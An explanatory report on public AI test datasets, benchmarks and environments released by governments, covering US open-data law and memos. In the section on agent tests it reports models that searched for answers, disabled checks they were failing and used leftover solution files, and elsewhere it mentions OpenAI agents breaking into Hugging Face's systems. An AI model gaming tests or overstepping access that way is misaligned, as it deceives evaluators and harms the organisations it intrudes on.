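# Public Datasets and Test Environments for Examining AI Systems: What Governments Release and What It Reveals

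## What outsiders need to examine an AI system

Governments release public datasets and test environments for AI so that people outside government can check how AI systems behave. These range from exam questions for chatbots to counts of the people a welfare office's software wrongly flagged for fraud. Several governments have promised such releases, but the promises vary widely in how binding they are. The intended users are researchers, journalists, civil society groups and auditors, all independent of whoever built or uses the system.

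Organisations also examine their own AI. But as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?*, the public tends not to find internal audits credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. Outside examiners are independent, but they start without access to data, past decisions and system logs, which Verma and colleagues count among the conditions for any effective audit. A government release can therefore be assessed by which of these it gives outsiders.

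### The parts of an examination

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, develops free testing software called *Inspect* with Meridian Labs. The software's documentation includes a sample set of questions about computer security. One asks which attributes to set on cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, and the expected answer is "secure samesite and httponly". To test a chatbot on even a very small set of such questions, an examiner needs access to the chatbot, test inputs (the questions), ground truth (the correct answers), a scoring rule for comparing the replies with those answers, and enough computing power and skill to run the test.

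Black-box access lets an examiner only send inputs and see outputs, while deeper access opens up the code or the model's internal calculations. Where a system has already made its decisions, a record of them can substitute for access. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) sorts outside audits of decision-making algorithms by what the auditor receives. Some auditors get only totals, while others get record-level data, with one row per person, and either the system's outputs for those people or a chance to query it. The worst-placed auditors get records without outputs, so they have to rebuild the model from a description of its type and settings and then audit the copy.

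Ground truth is easy to supply for a quiz because somebody writes the answers in advance. For a prediction about a person, it has to come from what later happens. It takes three years to find out whether a released prisoner reoffends within three years, and some outcomes are never discovered.

The scoring rule turns outputs and ground truth into a number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, wants this procedure to be strict and repeatable. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) gives the example of counting how many inputs from a specified dataset receive the accepted response. Counting is harder when the replies are free text, since good advice about cookies can be worded in many ways. Inspect can send each reply to a language model that judges whether it matches the expected answer. By default the judge is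 the model being tested, but the examiner can choose another.

A judge of that sort can be wrong, which is one reason evaluators need skill. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, published a guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider and every setting, and running each question several times, because a model's answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. All of this takes money and staff time, and the network concedes that outside evaluators are often short of both. It leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice.

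Access, data and compute can partly substitute for one another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that how much one can make up for another depends on what the auditor is looking for. Ground truth is harder to do without. Even in their controlled experiments, the researchers needed the true values to tell whether a simulated audit had succeeded.

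### Datasets, benchmarks, environments and software

A dataset is a collection of records or test items. It supplies test inputs, but it includes ground truth only if somebody has recorded the correct answers. For example, nobody can score a fraud model with a file of benefit claims that lacks investigation results.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It normally includes the inputs, the answers and the rule, so evaluators can give two systems the same test. Some evaluators call a single set of tasks an "evaluation", while others use that word only for the whole activity of testing. Benchmarks that a computer can score automatically are useful when time or expertise is short, though NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also warns that they cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation.

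A test environment is software, or a physical site, in which an AI system can act under set conditions while somebody observes it. Environments matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In one of Inspect's sample tests, the examiner gives a model access to an isolated Linux machine that contains a secret string of text. The model can run commands to search for the string, and it passes if its final answer includes the string. The situation in the environment serves as the test input, and the secret string is the ground truth. The isolation also keeps the model's commands from reaching other computers.

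Testing software sends each input to the AI system, collects the output, applies the scoring rule and keeps a log. UK AI Security Institute staff and their partners have connected one such tool, Inspect, to more than 20 model providers and added over 200 ready-made tests, which saves examiners a lot of programming. Examiners still need money for computing and access to the system, which its owner can refuse.

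### Tests for anyone's AI, and data about the government's own

Governments release two different things in the name of openness about AI. One is material for testing other people's systems. NIST has done this kind of work since the late 1960s, when it began evaluating automated fingerprint identification, and its *SI measurement and evaluation* lists tasks, challenge problems, testbeds, software tools and datasets among the things it develops. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use in place of "AI", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.) The systems under test mostly belong to companies and universities, so even a complete release of test material can leave it to those owners to decide who gets access to the systems.

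The other is information about AI that the government itself uses to make or prepare decisions. The agency holds the system, the case files, the record of what the system decided and anything later learned about the outcomes. It can release as much of this as the law allows and it is willing to share. The most limited release is a description of the system. For example, the Dutch government's algorithm register has an entry for Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam tried out for picking welfare applications to investigate. According to the entry, the model used 15 data points, and the city trained it on historical data and analysed it for bias. A citizen can learn from the entry that the system exists and roughly what it does, but an outsider cannot use it to repeat the bias analysis.

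### A worked example: the benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency runs a model that flags claims for a fraud investigation. Of 1,000 honest claimants in group A, it flags 150. Of 1,000 honest claimants in group B, it flags 100. The false positive rate is the share of honest people whom the model wrongly flags:

false positive rate = honest and flagged ÷ (honest and flagged + honest and not flagged)

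For group A that is 150 ÷ (150 + 850), or 15%. For group B it is 100 ÷ (100 + 900), or 10%. An honest person in group A is one and a half times as likely to come under suspicion as an honest person in group B.

To find this gap, an outsider needs the model's decisions, either from running it on the claims or from a record of what it flagged. The outsider also needs to know which claimants were honest and which group each belongs to. Zaccour and colleagues treat group labels as a separate requirement, and cite earlier research in which guessing people's group from other information gave unreliable results. The outsider must also choose to compare false positive rates rather than some other figure, and calculating them takes two divisions.

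The agency need only release four totals, the numbers of flagged and unflagged honest claimants in each of the two groups, and no individual files. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used totals of this kind in 2021 to compare how the Dutch tax administration's childcare allowance fraud model had treated men and women. The Institute could not query the model, but its figures served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. With only totals, an outsider has to trust whoever did the counting.

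Now take away the knowledge of who was honest. Suppose each group also contains 200 dishonest claimants, and that the full picture, which nobody outside can see, looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, flagged | 150 | 100 |
| Honest, not flagged | 850 | 900 |
| Dishonest, flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Dishonest, not flagged | 150 | 100 |
| All flagged | 200 | 200 |
| All claimants | 1,200 | 1,200 |

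An outsider who receives only the last two rows will calculate that the model flags one claimant in six in both groups, and may well report that it treats the groups alike. The overall rate doesn't show the difference in false positives, because the model also catches fewer of the cheats in group A and the two differences cancel.

In practice an agency usually knows a little more than that, since it investigates the people it flags. Say its investigators correctly clear 150 of the 200 in group A and 100 of the 200 in group B. Nobody has investigated the 1,000 unflagged claimants in each group, so the total number of honest claimants, the denominator of the false positive rate, is still unknown. If all 1,000 in group A were honest, the rate would be 150 ÷ 1,150, or 13%. If none were, it would be 100%. For group B, the same reasoning gives a range from about 9% to 100%. The ranges overlap almost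 entirely, so on this evidence alone either group could have the higher false positive rate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for some cases and those cases were not selected at random. Without further assumptions, the agency can calculate only a range for each group's rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem for fairness and accuracy together.

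Counting everyone without a fraud finding as honest would give 13% and 9%, which are too low for both groups and too close together. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) explains that a confirmed fraud is reliable information, but a missing fraud finding may mean that nobody checked the case, or that somebody checked and missed the fraud. An agency can fill in the missing information by investigating a random sample of the claims its model did not flag, though this takes staff time and intrudes on people who have mostly done nothing wrong.

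Amsterdam's Smart Check is a real example. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports calculated that the city's original model had a false positive rate of 43.88% for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% for Dutch ones. A different metric reversed the disparity. Of the Dutch applicants whom the model flagged, 39.60% turned out not to need investigating, against 33.33% of the non-Dutch. Both calculations are correct, but they use different denominators. The figures are also less certain than their decimals suggest, because the ground truth rested on staff judgements about whether an application was "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that its labelling was prone to subjective interpretation.

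### Tests without access, and access without tests

A public test is useful only to someone who can access the system. Inspect's ready-made tests need a connected model, typically reached with a key that the model's provider issues. Outsiders can buy keys to many commercial chatbots, but not to a benefits agency's fraud model. Government testers also depend on access. In a report on its ARIA evaluation programme, NIST (2025) defined the object of its tests as an application that it can reach through a programming interface, and it relied on others to submit those applications. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

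Access to a system's code or model is also not enough without test data. Amsterdam willingly gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documentation, but the journalists found that they could not verify the city's analyses without test data. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. Free use of the model would not have solved the problem either. Outsiders can invent claimants and change one detail at a time, which can show what affects the model's score. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net did something similar in 2023, using invented typical claimants and its own reconstruction of the family allowance fund's fraud model. But outsiders cannot calculate a false positive rate from invented claimants, because there is no fact about whether those claimants are honest.

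People disagree about what governments should release, and four views dominate. Some want governments to publish everything, including test items, answers and software, so that anyone can repeat an examination and find fault with it. Others want them to publish scores but withhold the test data, so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. NIST plans to do this in the programme described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Supporters of controlled access would let approved examiners work with sensitive data or models under set conditions, without a public release. Others think governments should release nothing about their most sensitive tests, because the details could help people misuse the most capable models.

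## What governments have promised and how binding it is

Most government promises to release AI data and test environments are research plans or policy statements, which a government can abandon without breaking any law. The firmest US promise is a 2019 open data statute, which covers all data that agencies hold, including the data behind federal AI systems. But it requires agencies to list far more data than they must publish. How useful any of these promises is to an outside examiner depends on whom it binds, what they must release, who may have access, what exceptions apply and who checks compliance.

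### Research plans and international pledges

In 2016 the White House published a National AI R&D Strategic Plan. Its fifth strategy was to develop "shared public datasets and environments for AI training and testing", and the updates of 2019 and 2023 kept it. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) devotes about four pages to this strategy, most of them about helping researchers. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, wanted students, small colleges and startups to have the kind of data and computing power that large universities and companies already had. It also said that agencies publish a lot of data, but that researchers struggle to find some of it and the rules for access differ from one dataset to the next.

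The council devoted about half a page to scrutiny. It observed that the public often has no way to evaluate companies' AI systems, and that some kinds of testing, especially of large models, cost too much for one institution to take on alone. It proposed following the model of NIST's facial recognition test, which gives outsiders some idea of how accurate otherwise private algorithms are. It suggested similar tests for voice assistants and recommender systems, the software that picks what to show people online. None of its examples is a test of a system that an agency uses to make decisions about citizens.

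Strategy 5 is a weak promise. It guides federal research spending, and the council wrote mostly about what agencies "can" or "should" do. It names no dataset that agencies must release and sets no deadline. An agency could release nothing without breaking any rule, and critics would struggle to prove that the strategy had failed.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* recommended a new strategic plan and testbeds where researchers could pilot AI systems in secure, realistic settings and bring new ones to market. Seven months later four senators introduced a bill on AI testing, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S.3952. The bill would set up a testbed programme by law. It still cites the October 2016 strategic plan "and subsequent updates" and names no successor. NIST has also planned a testing programme, but it will withhold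 the test data.

International promises are even less binding. Dozens of governments have endorsed the OECD AI Principles, which recommend that governments consider investing in open datasets that are representative and respect privacy, but the OECD cannot make a government publish anything. The datasets are again meant for research and development.

Commitments under the Open Government Partnership receive more scrutiny. Governments that join this voluntary scheme write action plans with civil society groups, and the partnership's own reviewers report on whether the governments delivered. The reviewers can embarrass a government but cannot force it to act. Canada, the Netherlands, Scotland and Australia have all used these plans to make commitments on how public bodies use AI or algorithms. Canada has committed to a public register of AI systems, and the Netherlands already has one. An entry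 in such a register, like Amsterdam's for Smart Check, lets outsiders ask about a specific system but does not give them anything to test.

### Why listing data is not publishing it

The OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019 as part of a larger statute, binds federal executive agencies but not state or local bodies such as a state police force or a city welfare office. The Act applies to any "data asset", which it defines as "a collection of data elements or data sets that may be grouped together". That could cover almost anything on an agency's computers, including the records it used to train an AI model and the cases it used to test the model.

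The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to carry out the Act. Shalanda Young, its director under President Biden, did so in memo M-25-05, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (Young, 2025). The memo narrowed the definition of a data asset to data that has some structure and belongs together logically, and left agencies "reasonable discretion" over how much structure is enough. A benchmark in a standard file format would very likely qualify. A loose collection of chatbot transcripts or investigators' notes might not, even if an agency would have to release it on request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A database that an agency obtained through a contract can count as a data asset even if a private company owns the contents, which matters because agencies buy many of their AI systems.

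Agencies then go through three steps:

1. They list every data asset in an inventory, apart from those on national security systems.
2. They work out which of these are "public data assets". The law must allow release, and the agency must also have published the data already, have a legal duty to publish it, or be willing to hand it over in response to a FOIA request.
3. They weigh the public interest in publishing each public data asset against risks to privacy, security, intellectual property and contracts. In case of doubt, Young wrote, openness should prevail.

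Only data that passes the third step gets a public link in the federal data catalogue, Data.gov. Everything else stays in the inventory as a description. The Act requires agencies to "make available" all their data assets in open file formats, but Young explained in M-25-05 that an agency can meet that requirement even if only its own employees can open the file.

If the benefits agency from the earlier example were federal, it would have to list the file that holds the claims, the fraud model's flags and the investigators' findings. The entry would name and define every column and explain how to request access. The rows would stay private because they are about identifiable people. Removing the names might not be enough, since somebody could identify the claimants by combining the file with other public information. M-25-05 calls this the mosaic effect and tells agencies to check for it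 before they release anything.

Outsiders can still learn from the inventory entry whether the agency records the outcomes of investigations and the sex or nationality of claimants, and so whether anyone could calculate false positive rates by group. They can then ask for the totals. The agency could also publish the totals without being asked, because M-25-05 lets agencies release a less revealing version of restricted data as a separate data asset. The agency has no duty to do this, and it may also redact parts of the inventory entry on FOIA grounds if it cites the exemption.

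M-25-05 singles out AI data once, in a list of ten criteria that agencies can use to decide which data to review first. That criterion covers data used to develop, test or measure the performance of an AI system. Agencies can choose which of the ten to apply, so an agency could follow the memo and still review its AI data last.

### Two memos, a year apart

The Act does not mention AI, but OMB has twice told agencies how the Act applies to AI data. In March 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024) told agencies to share their AI code, models and data with each other and with the public. In April 2025, Young's successor, Russell Vought, replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), which kept much of the structure but loosened several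 of the duties.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Is data for developing and testing AI a "data asset"? | It "is likely to" be | It "may" be |
| Duty for such data, where the Act applies | Publish it | List it in the inventory |
| Publishing the code of AI in use | Required, with four exceptions | Required "where practicable", with the same four exceptions |
| If part of a project has to stay secret | Release the rest where practicable | Not in the section on sharing |
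| Controlled access for outsiders | Offer it where practicable | Not in the section on sharing |
| AI in national security systems | Excluded | Excluded |

The most noticeable change, from "is likely to constitute" to "may constitute", does little to settle whether a given file is a data asset. That depends on the definition in the Act, which neither director could alter. Still, an official deciding what to do with a thousand files may well take the new wording as a sign that AI data is now less of a priority.

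The second row matters more. Young told agencies to publish AI data assets where the Act requires it, while Vought told them to list those assets in their inventories where it does. Agencies must still publish, because the duty is in the Act and in M-25-05, which Vought cites as current guidance. But someone who runs an AI project and reads only the newer memo could reasonably conclude that listing the assets is enough.

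The provision on partial release is probably the largest loss for outside examiners. Young gave the example of an agency that cannot safely release a model but can release the data on which it evaluated the model. Outsiders could have checked how many cases the test included, whether it covered the groups most likely to suffer from errors, and where the correct answers came from, although they could not have rerun it. For material that an agency could not publish, she pointed to controlled access through federal computing facilities, such as the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power, data and tools. Both provisions applied only "where practicable", so an agency could have found reasons to do neither.

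The four exceptions for code are the same in both memos. An agency need not publish code if

- a law or regulation restricts it, such as patent law, export controls or the rules on classified information;
- sharing it would create an identifiable risk to national security, confidential government information, privacy, or the public's rights or safety;
- a contract prevents the agency from sharing it; or
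- sharing it would create an identifiable risk to the agency's mission, operations, systems or staff.

The last two exceptions leave agencies a lot of room. An agency that wanted to keep a fraud model secret could argue that releasing it would help cheats avoid detection and so harm the agency's mission. That may often be true, but neither memo gives outsiders a way to contest the claim. The exception for contracts depends on terms the agency agreed to. Young encouraged agencies to buy code and data on terms that would permit public release. Vought advised them to keep sufficient rights to government data and avoid dependence on a single vendor, which protects agencies more than it helps outsiders. But he did specify that the duty to share AI code within the government covers code an agency bought as well as code it wrote.

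Neither memo covers AI that is part of a national security system, which broadly means a computer system for intelligence, military command or weapons. The Act also keeps these systems' data out of the inventories, so outsiders will not find even an entry for it. Both memos exclude test methods that agencies develop for general use, so they apply to the government's own AI and not to what NIST releases for testing other people's AI.

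Both directors noted that their memos create no rights for the public. A journalist who thinks an agency has wrongly withheld its test data cannot rely on either memo in court and has to make a FOIA request. Both memos require agencies to keep an annual inventory of their AI uses. Under M-24-10, agencies had to post a public version, with exemptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. This public inventory serves much the same purpose as the Canadian and Dutch registers.

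### What agencies have delivered

Congress gave OMB until July 2019 to tell agencies how to build their inventories. OMB did so in January 2025, five days before the end of the Biden administration. In the meantime, agencies built inventories without the guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the 24 largest agencies. Its *Open Data* (2020) found that all 24 displayed an inventory on their websites, but that there was little information on how often they updated it.

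The Act also requires OMB to publish a report on agencies' compliance every two years, starting in January 2020. GAO recommended in 2020 that OMB publish the report, and has followed up since. OMB replied in 2022 and 2024 that work was in progress, and in March 2025 that it had nothing further to report. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, returned to the subject in *Data.gov* in May 2026. The compliance report was still missing, according to a summary by the political news platform Legis1.

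The missing report matters more than it did in 2020 because agencies now have a deadline. M-25-05 gave them until September 30, 2026, to list all their data assets, put them in open formats and consult the public about what to release. Legis1 warned that agencies might struggle to meet it after the Trump administration's staff cuts. Without the compliance report, outsiders would have to check each agency's inventory to learn how much of the data behind federal AI systems agencies have listed and how much they have published.

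The National Archives' *Open Data* page records that the agency published its open data plan in August 2025, a few weeks after the deadline in M-25-05. Its inventory includes public and non-public data. Other agencies may well have done less, since the National Archives' job is to keep and share records.

Published data can also disappear. Data.gov is a directory that holds no data, so its links stop working when agencies take files down. Within weeks of M-25-05, the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) asked whether data might disappear from view as agency websites changed between administrations. A year later, Free Government Information's *CRS report on availability of federal data* included a passage in which the service cited media reports throughout 2025 that less federal data was available. Those reports concern federal data in general,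 not AI data specifically. But an examiner repeating an audit a few years later needs the same file, and a 2017 bill that would have required agencies to give notice before removing public data never reached a floor vote.

### Testbeds before Congress

S.3952 would require the heads of NIST and the Department of Energy to set up a joint testbed programme within a year of the bill's passage. Strategy 5 created no legal duty or deadline for test environments. The bill defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism, "virtual or otherwise", for rigorous, transparent and replicable testing, which covers software such as Inspect as well as physical laboratories.

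Some of the bill's details would suit outside examiners. The two departments would have to make their tests automated and reproducible as far as practicable, look for ways to reduce the computing power the tests need, and, where practicable, design versions for high, medium and low budgets. An evaluator with little money could gain more from a cheap version of a government test than from a place at a national laboratory. The bill also lists developing a "third-party ecosystem" among the programme's aims, and the departments would consult civil society as they saw fit.

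However, nothing in the testbed section gives a researcher or journalist a right to use a testbed or see the results. Companies would submit their models voluntarily. Each company would decide what to mark as confidential in its submission, and only the company and NIST could see that material. Nobody could obtain it through FOIA. The government could publish aggregated information that does not identify the companies, but a score without the model's name would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on that model. The departments could also use classified testbeds for the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons.

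Oversight would be mostly internal, with the two departments evaluating their own programme after three years and reporting to Congress. They would measure whether it had encouraged collaboration and whether more organisations were using AI. A testbed could do well on both measures without ever telling the public about a flaw in a system. This fits the sponsors' aims. According to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), the testbeds are meant to accelerate innovation for economic growth and national security.

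The bill's section on public data has similar aims. To speed up AI development, it would have the White House science office set priorities for government datasets "for training and evaluating" AI systems, including 20 datasets from federally funded research. An agency that created or improved one of these datasets would have to make it available to the agency's data inventory under the OPEN Government Data Act. The bill describes the data as publicly available but lets agencies withhold information from it.

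As of late August 2026, S.3952 was still in committee. The legislation tracker Modern Action listed its latest step as an order for a star print, a corrected reprint of the text. The House has taken up some of the same ideas in separate bills. In June 2026 its science committee advanced one that would give a permanent legal basis to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, and another that would do the same for the National AI Research Resource. A third would have NIST write voluntary guidelines on making federal data easier to use for training AI models, with no mention of using the data to examine them, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

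Money may limit what any of these bills achieves. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Congress would still have to appropriate. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" for everything the center would have to do. He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needs.

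## The case for publishing test data and tools

People who want governments to publish whole tests, including the answers, argue mainly that this lets others repeat them. If an institute reports only that a chatbot scored 83%, readers have to trust it. If it also publishes the questions, the correct answers and the software, a sceptic can rerun the test and check the score. The sceptic may also find a mistake in the answer key, try the same questions on a rival chatbot, or translate them into a language the institute didn't cover.

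Several organisations hold a version of this view, though none of the three described here would publish everything. When the UK released Inspect in May 2024, Ian Hogarth, chair of the institute that built it, said that successful collaboration on safety testing means having "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations" (UK government, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, 2024). The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute argued in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, that "the default posture should be to maximize transparency". In the United States, Partnership on AI, a non-profit with nearly 130 member organisations from industry, universities, the media and civil society, urged the government in 2025 to keep Strategy 5, the research plan's promise of shared public datasets and environments.

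### What a second examiner can do

To repeat a test, evaluators need the right set-up as well as the questions. The same model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it, because some hosts compress the model or limit how much text it can process at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to try a few questions first and compare the results with scores published by the developer or others. A large discrepancy suggests a problem with the set-up. Evaluators can't make this check with a secret test, because there are no published scores to compare with.

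Publication also exposes a common way of inflating a score. Evaluators often reword their instructions until a model performs well, which is legitimate if they want to know the most it can do. But if they reword them using the same questions on which they report the final score, they may only have found wording that suits those questions. The network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. It suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning the instructions on 70–80% of the benchmark, and reporting the score on the remaining 20–30%. Readers can check for this mistake only if the evaluator publishes the split and the wordings it tried and dropped.

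Publishing the results for each question also helps outsiders compare systems. ISED Canada gives the example of a chatbot that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On another 100 questions of the same kind, it might plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89, so a rival that scored 87 may be no better. The results for each question help show how much the four-point lead means, because the same two scores can arise in different ways. Suppose the rival correctly answered every question that the first chatbot did, plus four more. This is the strongest evidence that a four-point lead can give, yet if the two were equally good, all four questions would still favour the same chatbot one time in eight by chance. If instead the two differed on 24 questions, with 14 favouring the rival and 10 favouring the first chatbot, the evidence would be even weaker.

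Finally, outsiders can add what the makers missed. Most test-makers work in English, as do most people whose chatbot conversations end up in public datasets. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that French accounted for only 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large open dataset. A French speaker can translate a published test, or write new questions for it, without rebuilding the rest.

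### How Inspect runs a test

The UK AI Security Institute illustrates Inspect with a small benchmark based on the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether someone can tell that another person holds a false belief. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. Where will Hannah look for it? The correct answer is the pantry, since she put it there herself. Inspect handles the question in four steps:

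1. It reads the question and the correct answer from the dataset, which is usually just a table with a column for each.
2. It puts the question to the model, following a procedure that Inspect calls a solver. Here the procedure has three parts. Inspect adds an instruction to reason step by step, collects the model's reply, and then has the model criticise that reply and improve it.
3. It passes the final reply to a scorer, here a language model that judges whether the reply amounts to "pantry".
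4. It saves a log of the run, which anyone with the file can open in a viewer and read question by question.

The questions alone are not enough to reproduce the test. Someone who copied them but left out the second step, the self-criticism, would be running a different test and might get a different score from the same chatbot. The procedure takes up a few lines of code in Inspect. An outsider can delete one of them, run the test again and see how much of the score depended on it.

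Most mistakes show up in the log. The network recommends keeping a full record of both the model under test and the model that judged it, because averages can hide errors. A chatbot may have misread the instructions, put its answer in a format that the scorer did not recognise, or declined to answer. The judge may have rejected a correct reply. All of these lower the score for reasons unrelated to whether the chatbot understands false beliefs.

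Outsiders report faults in Inspect's ready-made tests in much this way. The UK AI Security Institute helped to start the collection in 2024, and Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it. Generality Labs asks anyone who finds a problem to upload logs that demonstrate it (*Inspect Evals*, November 2026 release). It no longer accepts code changes from the general public, only from contributors it has approved. Anyone can still read and run the tests, and propose their own for a public register.

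Other evaluators have adopted the software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and that more than 240 people have contributed to the code. Groups that share a tool can compare their results more easily. A bug in the tool can distort all of their results, but with so many users, somebody is more likely to notice it.

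### What an agent test adds

For an agent test, such as finding a secret string on a Linux machine, the examiner also supplies a goal, an isolated computer and some tools. Inspect comes with tools for running code, editing text, searching the web and operating a computer through its screen.

Inspect then sends the model the goal and a list of tools. The model generates a request to use one, for example to list the files in a folder. Inspect runs the command on the isolated machine and returns the output, which the model uses to generate its next step. This exchange repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, which the examiner can set in messages, seconds or tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A scorer then checks the result automatically. For a programming task, the scorer might run the repaired program to see whether it works.

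A score is hard to interpret unless the agent's limits are reported with it, because an agent that fails within 50 messages might have succeeded within 500. Inspect can also give a person the same task on the same machine, so examiners can judge whether an agent's failure is significant.

An automatic check tests only the result, and a model can get the right result in the wrong way. The network gives examples of models that searched online for the answers, disabled checks they were failing, and found solution files left in the test environment. Outsiders can look for such files if the environment is public, and they can see whether the model opened one if the log is public. Apart from warnings like these, the network's guidance does not cover agent tests. Its members intend to give them particular attention next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best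 practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The hardware need not be expensive. Generality Labs estimates that most of its tests need only half a gigabyte of free memory, though some agent tests need up to 32 gigabytes, and it recommends 100 gigabytes of disk space for the whole collection. A good desktop computer can handle this, but the examiner also has to pay for the model's replies. The UK AI Security Institute found that testing many models at scale also required somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to track and audit calls to model providers, and its own computers large enough to host models. Its Engineering Playbook, released in 2026, describes how it built these and links to the code that is public.

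### What other governments have released

Singapore, Japan and France have also released testing tools or data, but these differ in what they let an outsider learn.

| Release | What is public | What an outsider can learn | What the outsider still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and Inspect Evals (UK) | Software and over 200 tests | How a model performs on a known test, and why it failed | Access to the model and money to run it |
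| AI Verify (Singapore) | Software and a list of process checks | How a company tested its system, if it shares the report | The company's model and data |
| Project Moonshot (Singapore) | Software with benchmarks installed | How a language model or chatbot performs on those benchmarks | Access to the model and money to run it |
| AI Safety Evaluation Environment (Japan) | Software and datasets | How a chatbot does against Japan's official safety criteria | Access to the chatbot and money to run it |
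| compar:IA (France) | Conversations, votes and a leaderboard | What French speakers ask chatbots and which answers they prefer | Ground truth on whether the answers were correct |

Singapore made AI Verify open source a year before the UK released Inspect, which the UK government described as the first AI safety testing platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use. Unlike Inspect, AI Verify was designed for models that make predictions, such as how likely a borrower is to repay a loan. The software tests a model for fairness, robustness and explainability, and the company using it also answers questions about how it manages the system. Since the company normally runs the tests itself, AI Verify is closer to a tool for internal audits than to one for outside examiners.

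Project Moonshot, from the same foundation, is for language models and is more like Inspect. In its July 2026 guidance, the network described both as software that comes with many public benchmarks and records results in a standard way. It also referred evaluators to Singapore's *Starter Kit* for testing applications built on language models. Such testers must decide, among other things, which mistakes matter more. For a hiring tool, they weigh the risk of missing strong candidates against the risk of letting unqualified ones through, and the choice affects which metric they should use.

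Japan's tool turns two official guides, one on what to evaluate and one on how to attack a system to find its weaknesses, into runnable tests. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) released it for free on the software-sharing site GitHub in September 2025, including both the code and the datasets so that companies could build versions for their own circumstances. The release is useful even to people who never run the tool. A guide can call for fairness in general terms, but a tester has to write specific questions, and anyone who reads them can see what the institute counts as fair. The institute also expects the tool to help it explain Japan's position to other governments. About ten companies have been advising the institute on improvements since the release.

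### Rechecking the French leaderboard

Unlike the others, France's release consists mainly of data about how people use AI. On compar:IA, a visitor types any question and two unnamed chatbots reply. The visitor votes for the better reply and then learns which models wrote them. The French Ministry of Culture runs the site to make the public aware of the variety of models and to "create and publish open datasets of prompts and user preferences". By mid-2026 it had published about 208,000 preferences, covering more than 115 models.

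The project began as a way to gather French text for training models, and some people still use it for that. Of 25 people who answered an October 2025 survey about their use of the data, eight had trained models with it and five had evaluated models, based on percentages that Termignon and colleagues report. Before publication, a language model screens every conversation for personal information. If it finds any, the team removes the whole conversation, which happens in about 5% of cases. This protects users, but it probably also removes some of the most revealing exchanges, such as those about people's health or finances.

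The votes feed an official leaderboard. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns wins and losses into scores while allowing for the strength of each opponent. On the scale that such rankings usually use, the scores translate into a chance of winning:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

In June 2026 the top model had 1,153 points and the runner-up 1,146. By this formula, the leader would beat the runner-up only 51% of the time. The model in 50th place had 1,030 points, and the leader would beat it about two times in three. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* also warns that the scores reflect what users like, not whether the replies are accurate.

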